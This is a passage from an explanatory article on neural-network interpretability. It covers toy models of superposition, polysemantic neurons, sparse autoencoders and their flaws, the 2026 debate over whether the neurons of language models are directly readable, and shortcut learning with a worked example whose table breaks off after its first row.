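Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i in the hidden layer. The loss is the average of Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², where the importance Iᵢ is the weight on feature i's squared error.

The smallest case has two features and one hidden unit. For simplicity, each feature is either 0 or 1. If W = [1, −1] and b = 0, the hidden unit's activation is x₁ − x₂, and the two outputs are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). The table shows what happens when each feature occurs 5% of the time, independently of the other.

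| x₁, x₂ | Hidden unit | Output | Squared error | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 90.25% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 | 4.75% |
| 0, 1 | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 4.75% |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 | 0.25% |

The network recovers each feature when it occurs alone and loses both when they occur together, so the expected error is 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005. If the unit represented only x₁ and the network always output zero for x₂, the expected error would be 0.05, ten times as high. For features that occur with probability p, the two errors are 2p² and p, so sharing has the lower error only when p is below 50%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through this case in their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and point out that the network could do better by guessing x₂'s average instead of zero. But when p is 5%, this only reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.0475.

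The best use of the unit also depends on how important each feature is. If x₁ has importance 1 and x₂ has importance I, the loss is p²(1 + I) when they share the unit and pI when x₂ is ignored. With p = 5%, sharing is better once I exceeds about 0.053, so even a feature of minor importance is worth including. If I exceeds 19, the unit should represent only x₂. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size, they found the same three outcomes. The second feature was ignored, shared the unit or took all of it, and the changes between these outcomes were abrupt.

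Two features can share a unit this way only because of the ReLU. Without it, the first output would be −1 instead of 0 when only x₂ is present. Shi and colleagues calculate that the best linear readout of the shared unit explains only half the variance of each feature, however rare the features are. A readout with the ReLU explains about 95% at p = 5%. When Elhage and colleagues left out the ReLU, their networks represented only the m most important features.

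With two hidden units, three features can point in directions 120° apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the first feature is present, with strength 2, the hidden layer is (2, 0). Its dot products with the three directions are 2, −1 and −1, and the ReLU turns these into 2, 0 and 0, which are the original feature strengths. The first hidden unit is polysemantic because all three features change its activation. If all three features are present with equal strength, they cancel out and the hidden layer is the same as when none is present, so no method could recover them.

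Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with two hidden units on five features of differing importance. When the features were always present, the network represented the two most important in perpendicular directions and ignored the others. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network represented four features as two pairs of opposites, and at 90% it arranged all five in a pentagon. Larger layers can represent many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

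The toy model shows that training can produce superposition, but not that it does so in large networks. Its hidden layer has no ReLU, so features have no particular reason to line up with individual units. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their results carry over. The conditions for sharing also vary between toy models. In the model from *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), sharing helps only when a feature takes extreme values more often than a bell curve would predict. A feature that is either on or off meets this condition if it is on less than about 21% of the time.

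### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have enough neurons for all its features and still mix them. In the earlier example of a layer with one neuron for wheels and one for fur, a 45° rotation made each neuron respond to both features but left the features' directions perpendicular. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by the overlap between the features' directions, not by how many things a neuron responds to. A ReLU makes the neurons' axes special, which should discourage this kind of mixing. But the work on energy use showed that mixed neurons can use less energy than separate ones when some combinations of properties never occur.

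Chance can also give a neuron two features. In incidental polysemanticity, a neuron's random starting weights may favour both features, and training can then strengthen both responses. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), Lecomte and colleagues proved that such collisions can produce polysemantic neurons even when neurons outnumber features. As a rough illustration, if each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs of features should share a neuron (100 × 99/2 ÷ 1,000 = 4.95). Any two features can collide this way, whereas superposition works best for features that rarely occur together, so checking which features share neurons might help distinguish the two causes.

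A neuron that responds to several features can improve a network's predictions even when superposition is impossible. Bricken and colleagues imagine a language model with a single neuron that is either on or off. Exactly one of four equally common features, A, B, C and D, is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts that token perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always splits its prediction between two tokens, and this polysemantic neuron gives a lower loss of ln 2, or about 0.69. Bricken and colleagues also trained real language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules out superposition, and the neurons were still not cleanly interpretable.

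A neuron might also mean different things at different activation levels. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) propose NeuronLens, which assigns each concept a range of a neuron's activations instead of the whole neuron. Their concepts are the labels in standard datasets, such as sports or business news. For each concept, they calculate the neuron's average activation μ and standard deviation σ, and take the range from μ − τσ to μ + τσ, where τ sets the width. One neuron in a Llama model had moderate activations for news about computer chips and higher ones for technology stories with a business angle, such as subscription prices. When Haider and colleagues tried to erase a concept, altering only the activations in its range did up to 25 percentage points less damage to other concepts than silencing the neurons entirely.

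This shows that ranges can make interventions more precise, but it's weaker evidence about what neurons mean. The "neurons" are entries in the vectors passed between layers, where the axes are nearly arbitrary. The values of a random mixture of many entries would probably also form a bell curve with its own average for each type of news. The ranges overlapped heavily in early layers and in neurons less strongly associated with the concepts. Even where the ranges are distinct, they describe how later layers could tell a neuron's meanings apart but don't explain why those meanings share a neuron.

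Some neurons may look polysemantic only because people miss what their inputs have in common, such as the name "John" for the Llama neuron that responds to the Gospels and password cracking, or a wave for the neurons that do modular addition. Explaining these neurons requires a better description rather than a different set of directions.

Several of these causes could operate in the same network. Shi and colleagues say that nobody has measured how much each contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

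### Are some mixtures clearer than neurons?

If features don't line up with individual neurons, some combinations of neurons should be easier to interpret than the neurons themselves. In *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) tested this in a 256-unit early layer of a ResNet-50. They sorted images into 256 clusters with similar activations and treated each cluster as a direction. They then used an automatic measure of visual similarity to score each unit and each direction by how much its top five images resembled one another. In early layers, this measure had agreed moderately well with the choices people made in Zimmermann and colleagues' experiments.

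The cluster directions scored higher than the units and did better on a prediction test, even when the test images came from the middle of the activation range. Klindt and colleagues found the same pattern in recordings from 449 sites in macaque visual cortex and in human brain scans, where the clusters also carried over from one person to another better than single measurement points did.

However, clustering groups images that a layer responds to similarly, so we would expect the images in a group to look alike. Klindt and colleagues also found a gap between clusters and units in untrained networks, so training can't be the whole explanation. With 256 clusters for 256 units, the result is as consistent with perpendicular features that are rotated relative to the units as it is with superposition.

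### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE), which rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary, can look for more directions than there are neurons. For an activation vector x, it computes

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ·(x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢdᵢ

The first line is the encoder, which uses the weights eᵢ and the bias cᵢ to decide how strongly item i is present. The second is the decoder, which adds up the items' directions dᵢ, each of length 1, in proportion to those strengths. The vector b is another learned bias. Training minimises

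‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises differences between the original activations and the reconstruction. The second penalises nonzero fᵢ, so most of them end up at zero. Without this penalty, there would usually be infinitely many ways to build x from so many directions.

The three features 120° apart show how this can undo superposition. Suppose that the SAE has learned their directions, uses them for both eᵢ and dᵢ, and has no biases. Given the activations (2, 0), the encoder outputs 2, 0 and 0, and the decoder turns these back into (2, 0), so the SAE has recovered the values of three features from two neurons. Learning the directions is harder, because the SAE is trained only on activations, without labels for the features.

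### What sparse autoencoders have found

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors from a one-layer language model with 512 neurons. Their dictionaries had between 512 and 131,072 features, and they studied one with 4,096 most closely. One of the researchers rated a sample of 162 neurons and features without knowing which was which. The ratings covered the whole range of activations, not only the strongest. The median rating was 12 out of 14 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater couldn't form a hypothesis.

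That difference is very large, though it rests on one person's judgement. Automated tests also favoured features over neurons. For example, when a language model used the descriptions to judge which tokens a feature or neuron makes more likely, it was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

One feature responds to Arabic script. Arabic makes up only 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of those that activate the feature, and 98% of those that activate it strongly. Removing the feature makes the model worse at predicting Arabic, which is evidence that the model uses it. No single neuron responds specifically to Arabic. The feature is spread over at least 27 neurons, and the neuron that correlates with it most closely responds to a mixture of languages other than English. We would expect this mixture under superposition, because a text is rarely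 in two languages at once.

SAEs have found similar things in image networks. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Liv Gorton shows that the network's curve neurons leave some orientations undetected. An SAE found features for several of these orientations. It also split a neuron that responds to curves in two very different orientations, mainly into one feature for each orientation and a third that responded to both. As Gorton increased the sparsity penalty, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger. She suspected that the third feature was an SAE error. But a stronger penalty could also break up a feature that the network really has, so the experiment doesn't settle which description is right. Gorton presents these cases as examples, not as a systematic survey.

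Together, these results are good evidence that some directions are much easier to interpret than individual neurons in the same network. They don't show how many such directions a network has, because the researcher chooses the size of the dictionary.

### What sparse autoencoders get wrong

**Reconstruction error.** An SAE never reproduces the activations exactly. When Bricken and colleagues replaced the layer's activations with their SAE's reconstruction, the model lost 21% of the benefit that the layer provides. Their largest dictionary reduced this to 5.5%, but larger dictionaries may not be able to remove the error completely. Shi and colleagues report a formula that Engels and colleagues fitted to one layer of Gemma 2 9B, for the share of variance that a dictionary with N items leaves unexplained:

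0.186 + 2.708 × N^(−0.317)

Increasing the dictionary from about 16,000 items to a million reduces the unexplained share from 31% to 22%. If the formula holds for larger dictionaries, the share will never fall below 18.6%.

Some of the error comes from the sparsity penalty. If an item's true strength is 2 and no other item is active, the loss for an estimate f is (2 − f)² + λf. This is lowest at f = 2 − λ/2, so the SAE underestimates the item's strength even when it has the right direction. Some of the error may also come from features that no single direction can capture, such as the circle around which some language models represent the days of the week.

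A larger dictionary often splits one feature into several narrower ones. In one of Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries, more than 100 features respond mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. These may be real distinctions that the model makes, but a sparse autoencoder can also split features when the data has no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues on artificial data with two true features, in which a random dictionary of 1,000 items had a lower loss than the best possible dictionary of two. Finding 4,096 readable dictionary items for a layer of 512 neurons therefore doesn't prove that the layer has more than 512 features.

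Suppose a network represents "animal" and "dog" along two perpendicular directions of length 1. A picture of a dog activates both, so the ideal dictionary has a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2 units. An SAE can reduce this to 1.41 by replacing the "dog" item with one that points halfway between the two directions, because this item reproduces the dog's activations by itself with a strength of √2. The "animal" item then activates for every animal except dogs, which is called absorption. Its top examples will all be animals, so its precision looks perfect, but its recall is poor. Absorption doesn't increase the reconstruction error, so a low error can't rule it out.

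Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same network and data can learn substantially different features even when they differ only in their random seed, according to a study by Paulo and Belrose cited in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026). Other researchers have found that the features from different SAEs span similar spaces, and that the features that vary between SAEs contribute little to the reconstruction. This suggests that the SAEs often find the same information but divide it up differently.

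Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of training data instead of the seed. They compared SAEs for Gemma 2 2B with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of the same reference feature. For one type of SAE, only 2% of features were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although the reconstructions were already nearly as good as the reference's. Weaker matches could pair unrelated features. In another type of SAE, a feature for medical terms such as "cancer" was matched with one for mathematical expressions and code.

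Some features are stable across training runs. Bricken and colleagues trained a second language model from a different seed, trained a separate SAE on it, and found another Arabic feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first. A feature found in both models' SAEs is more likely to reflect what the networks learned than one found in only one SAE.

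## Can the neurons of current language models be read directly?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) gives researchers a second network to study, with its own errors and dictionary size. Researchers accepted this drawback because the original neurons seemed unreadable. In 2023, automated descriptions predicted activations well for under 2% of GPT-2's neurons. In 2026, researchers at Transluce (a nonprofit lab), Goodfire (a startup that studies the insides of AI models) and Anthropic argued that the neurons of newer language models are far easier to read. Critics doubt both the figures and how much such descriptions would explain about a model.

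### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues asked how many neurons Llama 3.1 8B needs to make a verb agree with its subject. Given the start of a sentence, such as "The athlete that the managers like", the model must rate "does" higher than "do". Its score m is how much higher it rates the right verb form than the wrong one.

To test a circuit C, the researchers let its neurons run normally and fix all the others at their averages. They then calculate

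faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅))

where m(M) is the score of the intact model and m(∅) is the score with every neuron fixed. They also do the reverse, fixing the circuit's neurons and letting the rest run, and call the resulting fraction completeness. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Suppose the intact model scores 4 and the fixed one 0.5. A circuit that scores 3.8 has a faithfulness of 3.3/3.5, or 0.94. If the model scores 0.7 without the circuit, completeness is 0.2/3.5, or 0.06. The second measure matters because a circuit with only one of two interchangeable neurons could be faithful, but the model would still work without it.

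In earlier comparisons, circuits made of SAE features were much smaller than circuits made of neurons. Arora and colleagues trace the difference to two choices. The first was to measure the MLP's output, which comes after the down-projection, the matrix that multiplies each activation by its neuron's output vector and adds up the results. No nonlinearity acts separately on each entry of that output, so it has no privileged basis. Using the activations before the down-projection instead made the neuron circuits about 100 times smaller.

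The other choice is how to find the important neurons. Ablating each one separately would take hundreds of thousands of runs, so researchers estimate the effects from gradients. A common method, integrated gradients, moves a neuron's activation in steps from its value on a contrasting sentence x′ ("The parent") to its value on the original x ("The parents"):

effect ≈ [a(x) − a(x′)] × average gradient of m along the way

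This estimate is noisy in deep networks. A newer method called RelP needs only one gradient. It treats the network as linear by freezing the attention weights, the scaling in the normalisation steps and the curved part of SiLU at their values for a given input. Where the network multiplies two signals, RelP halves the gradient so that it doesn't count their joint effect twice. The researchers used this simplified network only to choose neurons, and tested the circuits on the original network.

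With both changes, about 200 neurons (counted separately at each token position) gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness on new sentences, which closed the gap with SAEs. In a second task, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. Small sets of neurons handled the step from city to state, and steering them changed the answer.

These experiments show that researchers can trace some behaviours through the original neurons without training a second network. At least for these tasks, this supports claim (b), that the network uses a neuron's response as the concept. It is much weaker evidence for (c), because a neuron that helps choose "does" over "do" may also respond to many things unrelated to verbs.

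### Transcoders that copy neurons

Whereas an SAE reconstructs a layer's activations, a transcoder approximates an MLP layer's output from its input. It does this by activating a few features from a large dictionary and adding up their output vectors. Researchers adopted transcoders to avoid working with neurons, but Shabalin and Piotrowski compared 13 public transcoders with the layers they approximate and found that many of the transcoders' features are copies of single neurons.

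A neuron feature here is a feature whose input and output directions both match those of one neuron pole, with a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7. In late layers, neuron features accounted for over half of all feature activations. In Google's open Gemma 3 models, their share of late-layer activations rose from 57.9% in the 1-billion-weight model to 82.8% in the 27-billion-weight model. In early layers, the share was often near zero.

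Neuron features also recur more reliably when researchers retrain a transcoder from a new random seed. In a dictionary of about 32,000 features, 94% of the neuron features had a strong match in the retrained version, compared with about 9% of the others. In a dictionary of a million, the figures were 91% and 1%. But 11,500 of the 22,000 recurring features in the larger dictionary were not neuron features, so Shabalin and Piotrowski's counts don't quite support their conclusion that only neuron features recur. Neuron features also made up only 13–25% of activations in the dictionaries used for this comparison, so their share depends heavily on how researchers train the transcoder.

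The same study contains some of the clearest evidence against reading neurons directly. One of its tests measures how easily a feature's excerpts can be told apart from those of other features. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the excerpts came from their strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the excerpts came from the full range of activations. The study describes neurons as polysemantic over that broader range.

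Neurons also did badly on specific two-word phrases. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski picked the best transcoder feature and the best neuron, then checked the text that activated each one most. The phrase appeared in that text for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. Yet the neurons averaged 0.988 at separating the phrase from other text, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. As with the paper-title neuron, the test was too small to show that the neurons also responded to many other things.

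More neurons may help. In Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model with many more neurons, the best neuron's top text contained the phrase in 20.1% of cases.

### The cat-and-car neuron

The public dispute began in October 2026, when Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its founding examples. He had helped publish several of those examples, having worked on the curve detectors and CLIP's neurons at OpenAI before joining Goodfire. He presents the essay as informal and its thesis as a working hypothesis.

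The most famous polysemantic neuron is in InceptionV1 and responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape common to both. This is easy to test, because V shapes are as easy to draw as curves. A plain V should activate the neuron, and editing the V out of a photograph of a car should stop it from activating. But "V shape" is a broad label. If most other V shapes, such as collars and roofs, don't activate the neuron, then the label doesn't describe what the neuron responds to, even though it fits cats and cars.

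Cammarata also reinterprets the circuit that introduced many researchers to superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a car feature in InceptionV1 whose output seemed to spread into dog neurons in the next layer. They thought the network was storing the car feature there for later neurons to recover, much as the output layer recovers features in the toy model of superposition. Cammarata now reports that nothing later in the network reads that combination of dog neurons. He knows of no other published circuit like it.

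If he is right, superposition no longer has its best-known example in a real image network. Other evidence remains, such as the Arabic feature that Bricken and colleagues found spread over many neurons, but that finding comes from a one-layer model and may be weak evidence about current models.

In his main experiment, he retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to network design, keeping its size and training data the same. He had found almost no interpretable neurons in the original's last layer, but he judged 99–100% of those in the new version's last layer easily interpretable. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in smaller networks covered broader categories, such as many kinds of car, while larger networks had separate neurons for particular cars. Under superposition, we would instead expect unrelated things to share neurons when a network has too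 few.

The redesigned network shows that a network of this size can work without arbitrary mixtures, but it can't explain why the original had neurons that looked like them. To find out why, Cammarata retrained the original design and followed its least readable neurons through training. He reports that they came to respond to neighbouring subjects as well. All these results depend on his judgement of what is readable, though he has put the new network online for others to inspect.

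### Recursive generalization

Cammarata calls this spreading recursive generalization. A neuron starts with one response, then develops related ones, which may lead to others in turn. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself". Each step makes sense, but the last phrase doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

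Under superposition, features would share a neuron because they rarely interfere with each other, so we could infer almost nothing about the neuron's other responses from knowing one. Under recursive generalization, a neuron's responses should be related, so knowing one should give us some chance of guessing another.

Plausible stories about individual neurons can't show which of these explanations is right, because people are very good at finding connections. Annotators even saw patterns in BERT's random directions. A better test would be to collect pairs of responses from many neurons, shuffle half of the pairs between neurons, and ask raters who don't know which pairs are real how closely the two responses are related. If the real pairs are no more closely related than the shuffled ones, recursive generalization explains little. A second test could use checkpoints from training to see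 whether the "iy" neuron first responds to "do it yourself" in texts that also contain "diy", as it should if recursive generalization is right.

### Nine poles in ten

In the essay, Cammarata describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba. He estimates that about 90% of its neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

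He also warns against relying on these numbers, because they depend on how weak an activation has to be before the auditor ignores it and on what the auditor counts as one thing. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds more weakly to other voyages and to steam engines of the period. Some of its other activations looked unrelated to the ship until he noticed that the next word was often "boat". The auditing tool had missed this because it looked only at the text before each activation. When he considers only strong activations, he finds that about 97% of poles are not arbitrary mixtures, but this figure comes from small samples.

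The model, the tools and the standard all changed between the earlier figure of under 2% and the 90%, so the two can't be compared directly. Bills and colleagues required a description to predict a GPT-2 neuron's activations token by token, while Cammarata's audit tests whether a pole's activations have one main theme. Bricken and colleagues' low ratings covered the whole range of activations, not only the strong ones. Running the new audit on GPT-2 would show how much of the improvement comes from newer models being clearer.

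### Predicting a neuron from its description

Tigges and colleagues, including Cammarata, published the technical companion to the essay in November 2026. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, and tested three ways its neurons might be unreadable. A neuron might have no identifiable role by itself, its strong activations might be too varied for a short description, or its description might be too vague to predict anything.

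To check the first, they removed the weakest 92.2% of expert activations, which raised the loss by only 2.9%. For example, a loss of 2.0 would become 2.058, and the typical probability the model gives the correct next token would fall from 13.5% to 12.8%. They found that neurons have most of their effect when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. In ResNet-50, by contrast, Oikarinen and Weng found that weaker activations accounted for most of a neuron's effect, so ignoring weak activations may be safer in this language model than in an image classifier.

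Tigges and colleagues counted a neuron's roles by tracing which earlier neurons drove each activation and which later ones used it, then grouping activations with similar connections into what they call modes. Two texts with little in common can belong to the same mode if the network processes them in the same way. Most neurons had only one mode, or one that accounted for the overwhelming majority of their effect. Some had several, such as a Colorado neuron with a rare second mode labelled "Tornado". The researchers accept that some neurons really are polysemantic.

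AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways:

- A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- A model simulated the neuron's strong activations token by token. Putting these in place of the real ones repaired 73% of the damage from ablating the neuron, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
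- A model wrote new text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The third test is impressive because it requires new inputs, but a description could pass it and still leave out half of what the neuron responds to. The first test is easier than it sounds. Suppose a judge recognises 95% of the passages that activate a neuron and wrongly accepts 5% of random ones. If one passage in 1,000 activates the neuron strongly, the judge will accept about 53 wrong passages for every right one. Random text also contains few passages that are similar to the right ones but don't activate the neuron, such as passages about Utah when the neuron responds to Colorado.

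The simulation result is the most informative of the three because it measures whether the description captures what the rest of the network depends on. Oikarinen and Weng explained neurons in image models as weighted sums of concepts, and these explanations scored far lower on a similar test. But their explanations had to cover each neuron's whole range of activations, while Tigges and colleagues simulated only strong activations.

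### What a neuron writes

Most researchers describe a neuron by what activates it. Shone and Dunlap looked instead at what the neuron adds to the residual stream when it is active. They addressed three objections to studying neurons: that a neuron responds to unrelated inputs, that a model represents a concept differently from layer to layer, and that facts are spread over many neurons.

On the first objection, they found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still add a single concept. The Llama neuron, for example, adds "John" to answers about both the Gospels and password cracking, so it is polysemantic in its inputs but monosemantic in its output.

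The finding is limited to what a neuron does "at once", so a neuron could add one concept in one context and a different one in another without counting as an exception. The two poles of a gated neuron may also have quite different effects.

To address the second objection, Shone and Dunlap moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Otherwise, anyone reading a circuit would have to reinterpret the outputs at every layer. In response to the third objection, they say that the many neurons behind a fact mostly represent concepts related to it.

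They used the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to put an output vector into words. A Jacobian is a table of the rates at which later values in a network change when earlier ones do, and the J-lens averages these tables over many positions in text. In *Circuits Updates* (2026), Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average, and describe an improved version of the lens. The readings may therefore contain errors. A single reading may also be incomplete, since the vectors Hewitt trained had different effects at different strengths.

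### Larger models need more neurons per token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity in only one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) extends the test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. For each model, it measures how many of the strongest activations must be kept on each token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%.

The share of neurons fell with size in every dense family, meaning models that use all their MLP neurons on every token. In Gemma 3 it fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew 36-fold, so the number needed still rose:

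| Family | Sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

Reading everything that matters for one token in the largest Gemma 3 model would mean reading about 286,000 activations. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 because their circuits had to preserve one choice between two verb forms, while the goal in this test is to preserve all the model's predictions.

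Part of the increase may come from the test itself. Larger models have lower losses, so 2.9% of the loss is a smaller amount for them (0.058 if the loss is 2, compared with 0.087 if it is 3), and they had to stay closer to their original performance. The test also doesn't measure whether the neurons it keeps are readable, since a model could need 286,000 neurons per token and have a perfect description for each.

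inneratom-ai also criticise how Goodfire arrived at its figure. On each token, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B uses a few experts chosen by the router and one shared expert that is always on. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts (7.8%) but left the shared expert alone. Counting its neurons as well raises the share that they kept to about 18%. If the neurons of both kinds of expert compete in a single ranking, the model needs 12% of them to stay within the same loss. The model is still sparse by this measure, but less so than the headline figure suggests.

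The router may also make neurons look more selective than they are. If it sends mostly computer code to one expert, a neuron there can appear to be specific to code even if it can't distinguish code from other text. In two mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai sorted the same tokens with a simple clustering algorithm instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. They haven't yet tried this on the model that Goodfire studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token. If the result holds there, a neuron's description could still correctly predict when it fires, since the router is part of the model, but the description would be weaker evidence that the neuron itself had learned to recognise the concept.

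### The sceptics' replies

Three researchers responded to Cammarata's essay in October, before the companion paper appeared. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), another summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting, describes their views. Chris Potts of Stanford University thinks the essay is little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that the field understands less than 0.01% of what happens inside the most capable models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field's progress. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind finds the work interesting but doesn't think it significantly changes the outlook for interpretability. In IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026), Nanda objects that the claim uses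 the word "readable" too loosely.

Potts's description was fair for an essay presented as a working hypothesis with preliminary figures, but it fits the later experiments less well. According to the same summary, Cammarata said that some readers had taken his claims too far and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a later reply, praises Goodfire's work and notes that researchers took up this kind of interpretability partly to explain and anticipate harmful behaviour that nobody had expected. The evidence has a gap here, because descriptions that work on ordinary text may fail on the unusual prompts that produce such behaviour. The BERT neuron with three different labels shows how much a change of dataset can matter. The post also notes that nobody outside the leading labs knows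 whether the methods work on models whose designs are secret.

Goodfire has a commercial interest in the answer. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with the company, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The studies from Transluce and Anthropic support a similar conclusion, but they test narrower claims. Neither tests the 90% figure, which inneratom-ai plans to check with its own labelling study.

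### Disagreements about facts and about concepts

Some of this dispute would remain even if everyone had the same data. Two people could agree about every input that activates the *Titanic* neuron, yet one might count the ship, other voyages and steam engines as one subject and the other as three. No experiment can show which of them is right. Tigges and colleagues partly avoid the problem by counting modes instead of subjects, but someone still has to decide how similar two sets of connections must be to count as one mode. Researchers can fix a rule before they look at the neurons and report how the total changes under stricter and looser rules. Nanda's objection to "readable" is at least partly a disagreement that data cannot settle.

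Several of the disputed questions are factual, including whether a V shape activates the cat-and-car neuron, whether a neuron's offshoots are more closely related than shuffled ones, whether its description still works on unusual prompts, and how many neurons a model needs per token. How much weak activations matter is also a factual question, and the two sides are closer on it than their titles suggest. Tigges and colleagues say that they can describe a neuron more precisely the more strongly it fires, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found neurons polysemantic over their broader range of activation. It is still unknown which abilities depend on the weaker activations, and an average loss can't show this.

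Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% don't contradict each other, because they measure different things. Cammarata estimates the share of neuron poles that have one main function. Hilton's figure is the share of the model's inner workings that researchers understand, and those workings also include the attention blocks and the ways in which neurons combine. A researcher could have an accurate description of all 286,000 neurons that matter for one token and still not know why the model produced that token.

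## Why do networks learn shortcuts, and where in the network do they sit?

Suppose again that nearly all the water birds in a set of training photographs appear over water. A neuron that detects water lowers the loss almost as much as one that detects ducks' bills, so gradient descent strengthens both. It doesn't distinguish a property that determines the answer from one that usually accompanies it. Networks therefore learn shortcuts the same way they learn other features, and a neuron that responds to a shortcut can be just as easy to name.

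### What counts as a shortcut

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines a shortcut as a decision rule that works on the training data and on new data from the same source, but fails when conditions change. An overfitted rule, by contrast, fails even on new data from the same source.

To illustrate the definition, they trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and the moons were always in the other two corners. The network could tell them apart in at least three ways: by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller. All three also work on new pictures made in the same way, so an ordinary test can't show which one the network learned. When the researchers changed the positions, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network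 had used position.

Geirhos and colleagues also describe a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did much worse at new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. A neuron for that token could satisfy claim (a), that it responds selectively to a concept, and claim (b), that the network uses it as that concept, even though the network is using the wrong concept to detect pneumonia.

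Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on what people want from the network. Position would be the right thing to learn if the task were to report where a shape is. Some shortcuts have no name, such as fine-grained pixel patterns that people can barely see.

### A worked example

Networks rely on shortcuts even when another feature predicts the answer perfectly. A model with only two weights shows how this can happen.

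Each example has a label y, which is +1 or −1. The shortcut feature x_s has size 3 and matches the sign of the label in 95% of examples. The core feature x_c has size 1 and always matches it. Logistic regression computes

f = w_s·x_s + w_c·x_c, with loss = ln(1 + e^(−yf))

The product yf is called the margin, and it is positive when the answer is right. Gradient descent pushes each weight by the average of p·y·x, where p = 1/(1 + e^(yf)) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong label. When both weights are zero, p is ½ for every example, so the pushes are

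shortcut: ½ × 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 1.35

core: ½ × 1 = 0.5

The shortcut's weight therefore starts growing 2.7 times as fast as the core feature's, although the core feature is the better predictor. The table shows the two weights during training when each step changes them by 0.001 times the push. The last column shows how the model does on the exceptions, the 5% of examples where the shortcut points the wrong way.

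| Steps | Shortcut weight | Core weight | Push on shortcut | Push on core | Probability given to the right label on exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.35 | 0.50 | 50% |
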